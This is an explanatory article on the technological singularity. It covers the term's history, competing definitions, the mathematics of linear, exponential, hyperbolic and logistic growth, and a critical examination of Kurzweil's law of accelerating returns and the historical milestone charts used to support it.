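# The Technological Singularity and the Debate over Runaway Technological Growth

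## What the singularity means and which growth curves it could follow

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes too fast for unaided people to follow or steer it. In most versions, computers become better than people at research and then improve technology, including themselves, with each improvement bringing the next one sooner. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) described a future in which change is so fast and deep that it permanently transforms human life. He gave the date as 2045 in a Q&A about the book. Other writers use the word in a stricter or vaguer sense, and much of the disagreement over whether a singularity will happen is between people who have different events in mind.

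### Origin of the term

The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped lay the foundations of computing and died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about "the ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam described the conversation in a single sentence that gives no date and does not mention thinking machines. He left it unclear which of the two men had chosen the word, but later writers usually credit von Neumann.

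In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpassed every person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge applied the word "singularity" to intelligent machines. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt at the subject in print. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) argued that technology would soon produce minds greater than human ones. He saw four routes: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He called the event a singularity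 because people would have to throw away their models of the future when it came. He thought von Neumann had still been talking about ordinary progress, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would merely get more technical riches than it could absorb.

### Three claims under one name

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg found nine meanings of "singularity" in use, several of them in Vinge's essay. Most of the literature focuses on three claims.

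According to the claim of accelerating change, technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it. Kurzweil is the claim's best-known defender. The trend is supposed to be under way already, so historical records provide direct evidence for or against it.

The intelligence explosion is a proposed mechanism in which smarter systems build still smarter ones in a strong feedback loop, until machine intelligence far exceeds the human level. Such a loop could start without a long build-up, so Sandberg doubts that historical growth data can do much to confirm or refute the idea.

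The singularity can also mean a prediction horizon, a point beyond which we cannot forecast the future, either because change is too fast or because minds greater than ours have arrived. Vinge reported that science-fiction writers noticed this problem early. They had once set their galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now even their most careful extrapolations became impossible within decades.

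People often make all three claims together, but each can hold without the others, as some of the models in Sandberg's survey show. In a standard input-output model, an economy that reinvests all its output in production grows exponentially without any intelligent machines. Machines could also overtake people without any acceleration. If machine intelligence rose by the same amount every year from a very low start, it would seem to stand still for decades and then pass quickly through the narrow human range, because people are poor at distinguishing levels of ability far below their own. Even a simple market can be unpredictable. In a model by Hamacher, price and quantity adjust to each other in turn, and for some supply and demand curves the sequence becomes chaotic. Small errors in a forecaster's knowledge of the present then grow exponentially, so forecasts past a certain date are worthless.

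The claims can even conflict. Kurzweil extrapolates his trends up to the singularity and describes life after it, which is hard to reconcile with Vinge's view that the old models fail at that point. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) addressed this by weakening the claim about prediction. He wrote that seeing past the singularity is difficult, but that people can still use reasoning to make meaningful statements about what comes after it.

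Sandberg lists the emergence of superintelligence, the creation of minds smarter than human ones, as a separate meaning, but groups it with the intelligence explosion that would lead to it. The remaining five of the nine meanings are more varied. In "self-improving technology", better tools speed up the making of better tools, whether or not any of them can think. A "phase transition" is a shift to a new form of organisation, comparable to the step from single cells to animals. In a "complexity disaster", growing interconnection increases both the rewards and the instability of a system until it reaches a crisis. The "inflexion point" is the moment when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow. This makes the singularity the end of acceleration, which fits poorly with most other uses of the word. The last meaning is "infinite progress", in which the rate of progress somewhere goes to infinity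 in finite time, though Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, find this plausible.

### Five growth curves

Versions of the singularity claim differ mainly in the growth curve they assume. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, so the doubling time stays constant. Kurzweil illustrates the difference with lily pads that double every few days. The lake's owner goes on holiday after seeing that they cover less than 1 percent of the water. A few weeks later they have covered the lake, because seven doublings multiply the pads by 128.

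Kurzweil also writes of the "knee of the curve", the point where an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. An exponential curve has no such point, and the date at which it seems to bend upward depends on the graph's vertical scale. Kurzweil later granted that an exponential looks the same everywhere, and based the argument on the consequences of growth instead. A network that grows from 10,000 computers to 20,000 interests a few specialists, but the same doubling from 10 million changes society.

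One equation produces several of the curves:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is a measure of technology or machine capability, dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and k is a constant that sets the general pace. The growth exponent r determines how strongly the current level of A affects that speed. When A doubles, the speed stays the same if r = 0, doubles if r = 1, and increases by a factor of about 2.3 if r = 1.2. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that economists commonly use this form and that much recent work on self-improving AI has adopted it.

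Let A = 1 and k = 1 per year at the start. Every version then starts out growing at one unit a year.

| Year | r = 0 (linear) | r = 0.8 | r = 1 (exponential) | r = 1.2 (hyperbolic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 5 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

With r = 0.8, the solution is A = (1 + 0.2t)^5, which reaches 32 after five years. With r = 1, it is A = e^t, which reaches about 148 in the same time. With r = 1.2, it is A = 1/(1 − 0.2t)^5, which goes to infinity as t approaches 5 because the denominator goes to zero. This last kind of growth is hyperbolic, and the date at which A goes to infinity is a mathematical singularity.

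The doubling times show how a curve can reach infinity on a fixed date. With r = 1, A doubles every 8.3 months forever. With r = 0.8, the first doubling takes 8.9 months and each later one takes about 15 percent longer than the one before, so growth never stops but its percentage rate keeps falling. With r = 1.2, the first doubling takes 7.8 months, the next takes 6.8, and each later one is about 13 percent shorter than the one before. These infinitely many intervals add up to exactly five years, at which point A becomes infinite.

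Any r above 1 eventually produces the same result. In this example, the quantity becomes infinite 1/(r − 1) years after the start, so r = 1.01 delays this until year 100. Growth is exponential only when r is exactly 1.

Double exponential growth does not fit this equation at any value of r. Its percentage growth rate itself rises exponentially, and Kurzweil believes that information technology often grows this way. Ord gives the equation dA/dt = A log A, in which the percentage growth rate is the natural logarithm of A. The curve can start at A = 2, but not at A = 1, where the logarithm is zero and A would never grow. Starting from 2, A has 45 digits after five years, but it is still finite, as it is at every later date. The hyperbolic curve with r = 1.2, also started at 2, would reach infinity after about 4.4 years. Yet for values of A between roughly 4 and 330,000, the double exponential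 has the higher percentage growth rate. Very steep growth in a stretch of data therefore does not prove that a curve will reach infinity in finite time.

Logistic growth, the S-curve, levels off at a ceiling. Its equation is the exponential one with a brake attached:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling. While A is small, A/K is close to zero, the bracket is close to 1, and growth is almost exactly exponential. With a ceiling of 1,000, and A = 1 and k = 1 as before, the logistic curve is at 19.7 after three years and the exponential is at 20.1, a 2 percent gap that ordinary measurement error would hide. After five years they are at 129 and 148. Logistic growth is fastest just before year seven, when A passes 500. By year ten the logistic curve has slowed and is near 957, while the exponential has passed 22,000.

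The early years also give almost no information about the height of the ceiling, because raising it from 1,000 to a million changes the value at year three by less than 2 percent. Someone with only the early data can fit an exponential to them very well and still be badly wrong about the next decade.

There are reasons to expect growth to slow eventually, or even reach a ceiling. Sandberg points out that even if a civilisation spreads through space at the speed of light, the volume it occupies grows only with the cube of time, so growth that depends on physical resources cannot stay exponential for ever. Knowledge is less obviously limited by space, but if the number of useful facts about nature is finite, each new one may be harder to find. These arguments do not show that people would notice a limit soon. Hyperbolic growth can also level off, as Ord observes, but a hyperbolic curve may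 describe a very large rise quite accurately before then.

### Finite and infinite singularities

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) objects that many believers in a technological singularity are not predicting a singularity in the mathematical sense. They argue only for exponential growth, as in the function 2^t, whose value and slope are finite at every date. A hyperbolic function such as 1/(1 − t) does have a singularity, at t = 1. Walsh adds that whether growth looks exponential depends on the scale used to measure it, since exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Hyperbolic growth still goes to infinity at a finite date on that scale.

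Kurzweil agrees with Walsh on the mathematics. He states twice in his opening chapter that growth rates will remain finite but will be so extreme that progress will look like a break in history to unenhanced people. He later explained that he had borrowed the word "singularity" from black holes, specifically the event horizon, the boundary past which an outside observer cannot easily see. Densities at that boundary are large but not infinite.

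In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter instead defines a singularity as "infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time". He reserves "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level, which need not involve infinity. He expects the laws of physics to rule out a singularity in the strict sense, but would accept a planet converted into the most efficient possible computers as a reasonable approximation.

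Kurzweil and Hutter make different claims, so evidence for or against one does not necessarily apply to the other. A physical limit on computation rules out Hutter's singularity, taken literally, but not Kurzweil's, as long as the limit is high enough. A century of steady exponential growth in computing would support Kurzweil's claim but not the claim that a quantity becomes infinite. Sandberg fairly complains that the word "singularity" has led people to dismiss the whole idea as unphysical. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. The usual interpretation is that if a growth model reaches infinity on some date, the model must fail and something else must take over before then.

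The finite version of the singularity has no natural date, because an exponential curve has no special point. The date depends on a chosen threshold. Kurzweil chose 2045 as the year in which newly created machine intelligence would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. If machine intelligence doubled every year, a threshold a thousand times lower would be reached about ten years earlier.

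## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up because each stage supplies tools for the next. He set it out in a 2001 essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, and expanded it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He offers the law as a reason to expect past growth to continue, because a curve that fits past data is not enough by itself to justify that expectation.

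### Feedback, money and S-curves

A process that keeps its results can use them to get further results sooner. DNA, for example, recorded designs that had worked, so later evolution could build on them. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By 2005 they were designing new ones on computer workstations, which worked out many of the details. Kurzweil concludes that the pace of an evolutionary process rises at least exponentially, and he expects the same of its "returns", such as speed, efficiency and value for money.

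Successful technologies also attract resources. The computer industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars in annual revenue by 2005, and its research budgets grew with it. Kurzweil sees this as a second feedback loop that raises the percentage growth rate itself, turning exponential growth into double exponential growth.

Kurzweil argues that each technological method, or "paradigm", follows an S-curve, but that a new method takes over when the old one levels off, so the sequence as a whole keeps growing exponentially. This is his answer to the usual objection that exponential growth ends when a resource runs out, as it did when rabbits in Australia multiplied until food and space ran short. As a method nears its ceiling, research money moves to the alternatives, and the successor usually has a small market already. For example, engineers shrank vacuum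 tubes through the 1950s until they could shrink them no further. By then manufacturers were putting transistors into portable radios, and transistors soon replaced the tubes in computers.

Kurzweil counts five such methods in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. The fifth brought Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. He expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow. *Singularity review repost* (2012) mentions that the chip industry's own plans covered only two or three more generations, perhaps enough for a 100-fold gain, and that Kurzweil dismissed such limits because new methods had replaced old ones before.

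However, successions produce steady exponential growth only if they come at regular intervals. Suppose each new method raises performance 100-fold before it levels off. If every method lasts 20 years, performance grows by about 26 percent a year. If the methods last 20, 40 and then 80 years, growth falls to 12 percent and then to 6 percent. Four past successions are decent evidence that engineers can find new methods of computing, but weaker evidence about how good the next method will be or when it will arrive.

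Kurzweil also argues that an evolutionary process, unlike a rabbit population, draws on resources that are "relatively unbounded". These are its own growing stock of good designs and the disorder around it, such as mutations or changing markets, which keeps producing new options. He accepts that matter and energy set a final limit, but in 2001 he did not expect it to constrain growth until later centuries.

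### The six epochs

Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution and divides the history of the universe into six epochs. Atoms and molecules hold information in the first epoch, DNA in the second, brains in the third, and human technology in the fourth. The singularity begins in the fifth, when people merge with their technology. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth and turns the matter of the universe into something like a computer. Each epoch uses the information processing of the one before to create the next.

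This lets Kurzweil draw on billions of years of evidence instead of a few centuries of machines, as he does in his charts of historical milestones. It also extends the idea of succession, since progress can continue to speed up by moving to a faster medium. Kurzweil estimates that the most advanced mammals gained about a cubic inch of brain matter every 100,000 years, while computers double in capacity every year.

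It is less clear what has been growing exponentially through all these epochs. Kurzweil rejects complexity, because a better solution is sometimes a simpler one. He chooses "order", which he defines as information that fits a purpose. But he also says that order needs a separate measure of success for each situation, such as survival for living things and perhaps economic success for technology. Without a common unit, the claim that order has grown exponentially from bacteria to microchips is an analogy that no measurement could confirm.

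### The equations

The argument is easier to check for computers, where Kurzweil supplies a model. Let V be computing power per unit of cost, and W the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is the equation for exponential growth:

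W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

W₀ is the knowledge at the start. If c₁c₂ is 0.35 per year, knowledge and computing power both double about every two years, forever.

To get double exponential growth, Kurzweil adds spending on computing, N, and lets it grow exponentially as well. Knowledge now grows in proportion to the total amount of computing, which is spending times power per unit of cost:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

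The solution is:

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

The percentage growth rate of knowledge (W) rises in proportion to spending. If knowledge initially doubles every three years and spending doubles every ten, the doubling time of knowledge falls to 18 months after ten years and nine months after twenty. Over those twenty years, knowledge grows about 22,000-fold, compared with about 100-fold if spending stays constant.

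In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil derives a different formula, V = Ca(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t), which he mistakenly calls a double exponential. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the formula reduces to a constant times exp(kt²), whose percentage growth rate rises linearly. The formula he fitted to the computing data in the same essay is a true double exponential, so the mistake is only in the derivation. He corrected it in the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005).

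The model assumes no diminishing returns. Over time, a unit of computing power continues to add the same amount of knowledge, and a unit of knowledge continues to add the same amount of computing power. Kurzweil calls this conservative because innovations tend to multiply one another's effects. For example, a better circuit and a better algorithm, each twice as good, together make a computer four times as fast.

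The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) had already tried the multiplying version in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He set V = e^W, where V is computing power and W is knowledge, so that each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, computing power follows an ordinary Moore's law. If computers do the research, V becomes infinite at a finite date. Moravec thought V = e^W was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and a larger stock takes more computing to search. But weaker versions such as V = e^√W also made V infinite at a finite date. He got plain exponential growth only when he reduced the relation to V = W.

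Kurzweil's finite result therefore depends on an equation that leaves out the multiplication he describes. He shows in the appendix that stronger feedback would lead to infinite knowledge, but rejects that result because it is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because past data match a double exponential. He also suggests an alternative equation, dW/dt = W + W ln W, which yields a double exponential too. Its second term represents the growing value of a network. These are reasonable grounds for choosing a curve, but they rest on the data and a judgement about physics, so the premises of the law cannot count as independent support for the curve.

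Spending raises a similar problem. Kurzweil's premise is that success attracts money, but in his equations spending, N, grows on a fixed schedule whatever happens to V. If spending instead grew in proportion to knowledge, W, then dW/dt would be proportional to W², and W would become infinite in finite time. Moravec found the same when he let the number of computers rise with knowledge. Any exponent above 1 has this result, so even a weak response is enough. If N rose with W^0.1, for example, the exponent would be 1.1. Taken literally, Kurzweil's premise about money leads to the hyperbolic growth that he rejects. His version avoids it but needs budgets that grow exponentially for as long as the trend lasts, and an economy that can pay for them.

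Kurzweil's own history does not fit the model either. In the equations, a thousandfold rise in spending raises the percentage growth rate a thousandfold. He reports that the doubling time for computing power per dollar fell from three years early in the 20th century to one year at its end, so the growth rate tripled. Spending on computers rose far more, from a handful of projects to a trillion-dollar industry. Under the model, even a thousandfold rise would have cut the doubling time from three years to about one day. Each dollar must have bought a smaller and smaller percentage gain, which the model's constants rule out.

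### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil also applies the law to technology as a whole. He estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade. He predicts roughly 20,000 years of progress in the 21st century, measured at the rate of the year 2000, with the first 100 years of that progress taking 25 calendar years.

Both figures are easy to test. If the rate is one year of progress per year in 2000 and doubles every ten years, the rate t years later is 2^(t/10). Total progress is the area under that curve:

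P(t) = (10/ln 2)(2^(t/10) − 1)

If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, t years produce (10/ln 2)(2^(t/10) − 1) years of progress at the initial rate. That comes to about 67 years of progress in the first 25 years and about 14,800 in a century. The first 100 years' worth of progress would take almost 30 years.

Kurzweil's figures match a cruder calculation that applies the rate of progress reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. It counts the decade from 2000 to 2010 at twice the 2000 rate, the next decade at four times the 2000 rate, and so on.

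| Period | Kurzweil's figure | Smooth doubling every ten years | Each decade at its final rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–2000 | 25 years (2001), 20 years (2005) | 14 years | 20 years |
| 2000–2025 | 100 years | 67 years | 100 years |
| 2000–2100 | 20,000 years | 14,800 years | 20,460 years |

Kurzweil's belief that the acceleration is itself accelerating does not reconcile his two figures, a century of progress by 2025 and 20,000 years of progress over the whole 21st century. No constant or shrinking doubling time gives both. A total of 20,000 years requires a doubling time of 9.5 years instead of ten, while a century of progress by 2025 requires about 7.4 years. If the doubling time stayed at 7.4 years, the 21st century would bring more than 120,000 years of progress, and if it kept shrinking, the total would be higher.

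In the book, Kurzweil also writes that 20 years' worth of progress would take 14 years from 2000, and the next 20 years' worth only seven. In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess argues that this reasoning quickly becomes absurd if taken literally. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. Kurzweil's rule does not require the intervals to keep halving, though. When the rate of progress doubles every ten years, successive 20-year portions take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and progress never becomes infinite.

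### What a year of progress measures

A forecast of 14,800 years of progress would be nearly as startling as one of 20,000, so the exact figure matters less than how Kurzweil measures progress. He equates the rate of progress with the rate at which people adopt new paradigms, rather than with the growth of computing power, which he thought was doubling every year. In the notes to the book, he measures adoption by the time an invention took to reach a quarter of the US population. The telephone took 35 years, radio 31 and the World Wide Web seven.

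The doubling time comes from how fast these adoption times shrank. They fell by about 0.6 percent a year from the telephone to radio and again from radio to television. They then fell by 1 percent a year from television to the personal computer, 2.6 percent from the personal computer to the mobile phone, and 7.4 percent from the mobile phone to the Web. At 7.4 percent a year, adoption times halve about every nine years, which Kurzweil rounds to a decade.

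The figure depends on a single pair of inventions. Kurzweil also gives the average decline in adoption time from radio to the Web, 1.6 percent a year. At that pace adoption times halve only about every 44 years, and the 21st century would bring roughly 240 years of progress. The yearly percentages rise along the list, so he has some reason to prefer the latest one, but choosing between two figures from the same list changes the forecast more than 80-fold.

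Speed of adoption is also a doubtful measure of progress. The Web spread quickly partly because many households already had a computer and a telephone line, whereas the first telephone companies had to string the wires. Quick adoption can reflect earlier investment, and a new product can spread faster than an old one without mattering more.

*How Much Progress?*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), raises a more basic objection. If progress had always doubled every ten years, the decade from 1992 to 2002 would have matched everything people achieved between 1,000,000 BC and 1992. Kurzweil could reply that the doubling time used to be longer, which makes the past count for more, but this helps him only a little. He writes that the first 20 years of the 20th century brought more advancement than the whole of the 19th. With a ten-year doubling time, those 20 years,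 which included the first aeroplanes, the mass-produced car and general relativity, are worth about 15 days of progress at the 2000 rate. A doubling time of 14 years, which fits the book's estimate that the whole century was worth 20 years at that rate, raises this to about three months.

Kurzweil thinks the acceleration also matches common sense, but the think tank ITIF (2019) points out that people have had this impression before. When the historian Henry Adams saw a huge electric dynamo at the Paris exhibition of 1900, he felt that sudden new forces had broken his "historical neck". By Kurzweil's ten-year rule, progress in 1900 was about a thousand times slower than in 2000.

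### Fields that stopped accelerating

Some technologies, with transport the standard example, have hardly accelerated for decades. The World Economic Forum's *Why aren't we all driving flying cars?* (2015) observes that modern transport would look fairly familiar to someone from the 1950s, unlike communications or entertainment. Science Questions with Surprising Answers (2013), a physics website, points out that the aircraft speed record had stood for 37 years and the height of the world's tallest building has grown roughly linearly. IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse* adds that food and energy improve far more slowly than transistors. In *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the reviewer suspects Kurzweil of cherry-picking his examples.

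Top speed is an incomplete measure of progress in transport. Engines have become more efficient, vehicles lighter and road travel much safer, but few of these gains look exponential. Transport had money, competition and a long series of new methods, from railways to jet engines, yet its top speeds still levelled off. This fits poorly with Kurzweil's claim that his law holds for every evolutionary process.

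Kurzweil responds by concentrating on information technologies. In 2001, he wrote that the law applies to "all of technology", and that information technologies allow especially precise measurements of it. In 2005, he claimed exponential growth in power and price-performance for "essentially all information technologies". This narrower claim deals with the aircraft example but leaves a gap in the argument, because the singularity is supposed to transform all of human life. Kurzweil fills the gap by predicting that information technology will eventually include all economic and cultural activity.

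This prediction is most plausible where a lack of information holds a field back. Genome sequencing improved enormously once machines could read and process DNA cheaply. The prediction is less plausible where progress depends on energy, materials or long trials. Aircraft designers have used computers for decades, and their software has improved greatly, yet the speed record from 1976 still stands. The prediction also risks being circular, because no field can be a counterexample if a field counts as an information technology only once it starts to grow exponentially.

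In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil includes the narrower claim in his statement of the law, saying that information technologies become exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next stage easier to design. He keeps the six epochs, the date of 2045 and the view that growth rates will stay finite. He expects the fifth epoch to begin in 2029, when he predicts a computer will pass a demanding version of the Turing test by seeming human in written conversation. He also moves the knee of the curve, which he thought in 2005 that technology was just reaching, and now places the steep part in the early 2020s.

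In the 2024 book, Kurzweil also puts the doubling time for the price-performance of computing at about 16 months, which counts against the second level of exponential growth. In 2005, he wrote that the doubling time was about a year, down from three years and then two during the 20th century. If the growth rate had kept rising, the doubling time should have fallen well below a year by now.

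## Whether the milestones of history show acceleration

Kurzweil's adoption times go back only as far as the telephone, so they cannot support the widest form of the law, which covers biological evolution as well as technology. For that he turns to lists of historical milestones. In a chart titled "Countdown to Singularity", he plots major events from the origin of life to the personal computer. Each point's horizontal position shows how many years ago the event happened, and its height shows how many years passed before the next event. Both axes are logarithmic, with each step along an axis multiplying the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line, which Kurzweil takes as evidence of continual acceleration. He adds a version that combines fifteen lists by different authors, and another that uses "canonical milestones" the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis had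 distilled from thirteen lists.

### How to read the chart

The canonical milestones are the easiest to check because *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) reprints their dates. Five of them work out as follows.

| Event | Years before 2000 | Next event | Gap in years | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion | First cells with nuclei | 2 billion | 50% |
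| First stone tools | 2.2 million | *Homo sapiens* | 1.6 million | 75% |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | Wheel and writing | 6,100 | 55% |
| Renaissance, printing press | 539 | Industrial Revolution | 314 | 58% |
| Modern physics, radio, cars | 100 | DNA structure, transistor | 50 | 50% |

The origin of life is at the top left of the chart and modern physics is near the bottom right. In the full list, the gap is always between 34 and 90 percent of the event's age, and a roughly constant ratio gives a straight line on logarithmic axes. If milestones had come at a steady pace, such as one every million years, the gaps would be equal and the points would form a horizontal line.

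The slope does not fit Kurzweil's law, though. If every gap is half the event's age, the rate of milestones doubles each time the distance to the present halves, and becomes infinite at the present. Korotayev points out that this is hyperbolic growth, whereas Kurzweil's law describes exponential or double exponential growth.

### The fifteen lists

Kurzweil anticipates the complaint that he picked milestones to fit his trend line. He replies that lists of milestones from the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History, the astronomer Carl Sagan and others show the same trend.

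Modis, who had collected the data, explains in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that he had tried to find independent sources and "did not succeed very well". The biochemist Paul Boyer gave him one list without dates, so Modis supplied them. Another list consisted of Modis's own guesses, and the remaining twelve had heavily influenced both. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Kurzweil then added a fifteenth list, which was Modis's average of thirteen of the others.

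According to Modis, only Sagan's list covers the whole span from the Big Bang to the Internet with dates. Sagan compressed the history of the universe into one calendar year, in which a day stands for about 41 million years and a second for about 475 years. His entries come about every 40 million years from 570 million to 41 million years ago, and about every 480 years over the last 4,800 years. As Modis suspected, he seems to have chosen about one event for each day or second in these stretches, which form flat steps on Kurzweil's chart. The calendar format explains the even spacing, so the steps are poor evidence for a steady pace, but the most complete list also gives no support to acceleration during recorded history.

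The most recent part of the trend line has the least support, although a forecast depends on it most. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis wrote that he added his own list partly because the other authors neglected the 20th century. For example, a list from a symposium at the University of California, Los Angeles, ends with the appearance of humans two million years ago. The points for the transistor and the Internet therefore rest almost entirely on Modis's judgement.

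A weaker version of Kurzweil's reply is still defensible, since old milestones lie further apart than recent ones in each of the lists. But their compilers wrote within a few decades of one another and drew on much the same textbook events, so they could easily share a bias.

### Why the line comes out straight

The points fall close to a straight line partly because of how the chart is constructed. An event's age is the sum of its own gap and all the later gaps, so the two axes are not independent. A gap can never exceed the event's age, and a gap one tenth of the age puts the point only one step below the diagonal on a chart about nine steps high. If someone scattered 27 dates at random along a logarithmic timeline from ten billion years ago to five years ago, a straight line would typically account for about 97 percent of the variation in the logarithms of the gaps.

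Modis's method made his series even more regular. He sorted 302 dates into time buckets that widened logarithmically towards the past, choosing the buckets so that each held one cluster of events, and treated each cluster as a milestone. He defends this choice by saying that the clusters were obvious when he plotted the dates on ordinary scales, but using wider buckets for older dates will tend to place older milestones further apart.

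List-makers also divide the recent past more finely. One canonical milestone combines the Cambrian explosion, when most major animal groups appeared, with the first land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, a span of some 200 million years. The Renaissance, the Industrial Revolution, modern physics and the transistor each get their own milestone. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had already asked, in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), whether such trends amount to lines drawn through arbitrarily chosen events.

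The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber offers an explanation for the bias. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), he builds his own series by counting back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years. The spread of modern humans from Africa comes 512 lifetimes before 2040, the bow and arrow 256, agriculture 128 and writing 64. Each interval is half the one before, down to one lifetime for the society that emerged after the Second World War and half a lifetime for the personal computer and the Web. He puts the error in each date at not much more than 10 percent.

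He then warns readers not to trust the pattern too much. He was born in 1963, could not expect to live long past 2040, and would like to see the convergence, so he might be inclined to notice the events that fit. A historian in 1525 could have found the same pattern. Western book printing came in about 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that. If the intervals had kept halving, history would have converged around 1540.

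Schmidhuber suggests that people and history books may give equal space to longer and longer intervals as they go further back, so that the period from four to eight lifetimes ago gets as much space as the period from two to four. An author who named one event per interval would reproduce Kurzweil's line even if the pace of change had been constant.

This is a good reason to distrust the line, but it does not show that the pace was constant. Archaeologists find stone hand axes of broadly similar design across more than a million years, and historians' tendency to forget older events cannot explain that. Some acceleration between the Stone Age and the present is hard to deny, but the chart is much weaker evidence that it followed one formula for four billion years.

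### Extending the line

Kurzweil's chart stops with the personal computer. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum extended it to the month before he was writing and found that major inventions should have been arriving about a week apart by then. The writer Kevin Kelly explained on his site The Technium that a chart of this kind always puts the singularity at time zero, the present.

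Kurzweil replied to Drum that nobody can validly extend such a chart, because a logarithmic axis of time before the present cannot show the future. He had meant only to show that change had accelerated in the past. In his response to Kelly, he called the extension "utterly invalid". He is right about the axis, but this means the chart cannot support his forecast for 2045. He bases the forecast instead on shorter records, such as the adoption times.

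Others have tried to find the date towards which the milestones converge. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov replaced each gap with a rate, which is one divided by the number of years to the next event. Using his own list of "phase transitions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc, he arrived at 2004. Korotayev later fitted a curve to Modis's milestones and got:

y = 2.054/(2029 − t)

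Here t is the calendar year and y is the number of milestones per year. The formula gives about one milestone per century in 1829 and one per millennium in AD 29. Korotayev found nearly the same curve for Panov's list, with the rate becoming infinite in 2027. Both fits have an R² of 0.999, so they account for 99.9 percent of the variation.

Panov's and Modis's lists test Kurzweil's claim about independent sources better than his own fifteen lists do. Panov and Modis worked separately and shared no sources, and 27 of Panov's 30 references were Russian works or Russian translations. Panov did not use Modis's buckets, yet the gaps between his events also range from roughly 40 to 80 percent of each event's age. The pattern therefore does not depend on one person's list. It could still come from a way of remembering history that Russian and Western authors share. An R² of 0.999 is also less impressive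 when random dates produce about 0.97.

The date of convergence is much less certain than the slope. Moving it by 25 years hardly changes the fit for events more than a few centuries old, so the date depends mostly on the last few entries. Panov got 2004 and Korotayev 2027 from almost the same list, Schmidhuber used 2040, and one of Kurzweil's fifteen lists, by Richard Coren, counts its latest events back from 2140.

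Korotayev does not expect progress to become infinite in the late 2020s. World population growth followed the same kind of curve until the early 1970s, then began to slow decades before the curve would have reached infinity. He thinks the milestones mark a similar turning point and that the slowdown has already begun. Panov also went on to study a slowdown in science and technology. The hyperbola has to fail by 2029 at the latest, but even the most recent milestones fit it, so the evidence for a slowdown comes mainly from the comparison with population.

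### Modis's S-curve

Modis thinks the milestones follow a logistic curve. He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. He assumes all the milestones are equally important, so the complexity each one adds is a constant divided by the time until the next, and depends on nothing else. By this measure, the milestone that groups DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy added about 44 million times as much complexity as the origin of life.

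In 2002, Modis fitted curves to the complexity added by each milestone, using milestone number instead of calendar year. He gave the logistic fit a confidence level of 70 percent and the exponential fit 30 percent. The logistic curve put the fastest growth around 1990, with later milestones increasingly far apart. He concluded from its symmetry that the universe was about halfway through its life. He cautioned that the confidence levels left out some sources of error, and in 2006 he wrote that there were too many uncertainties to take the fits seriously.

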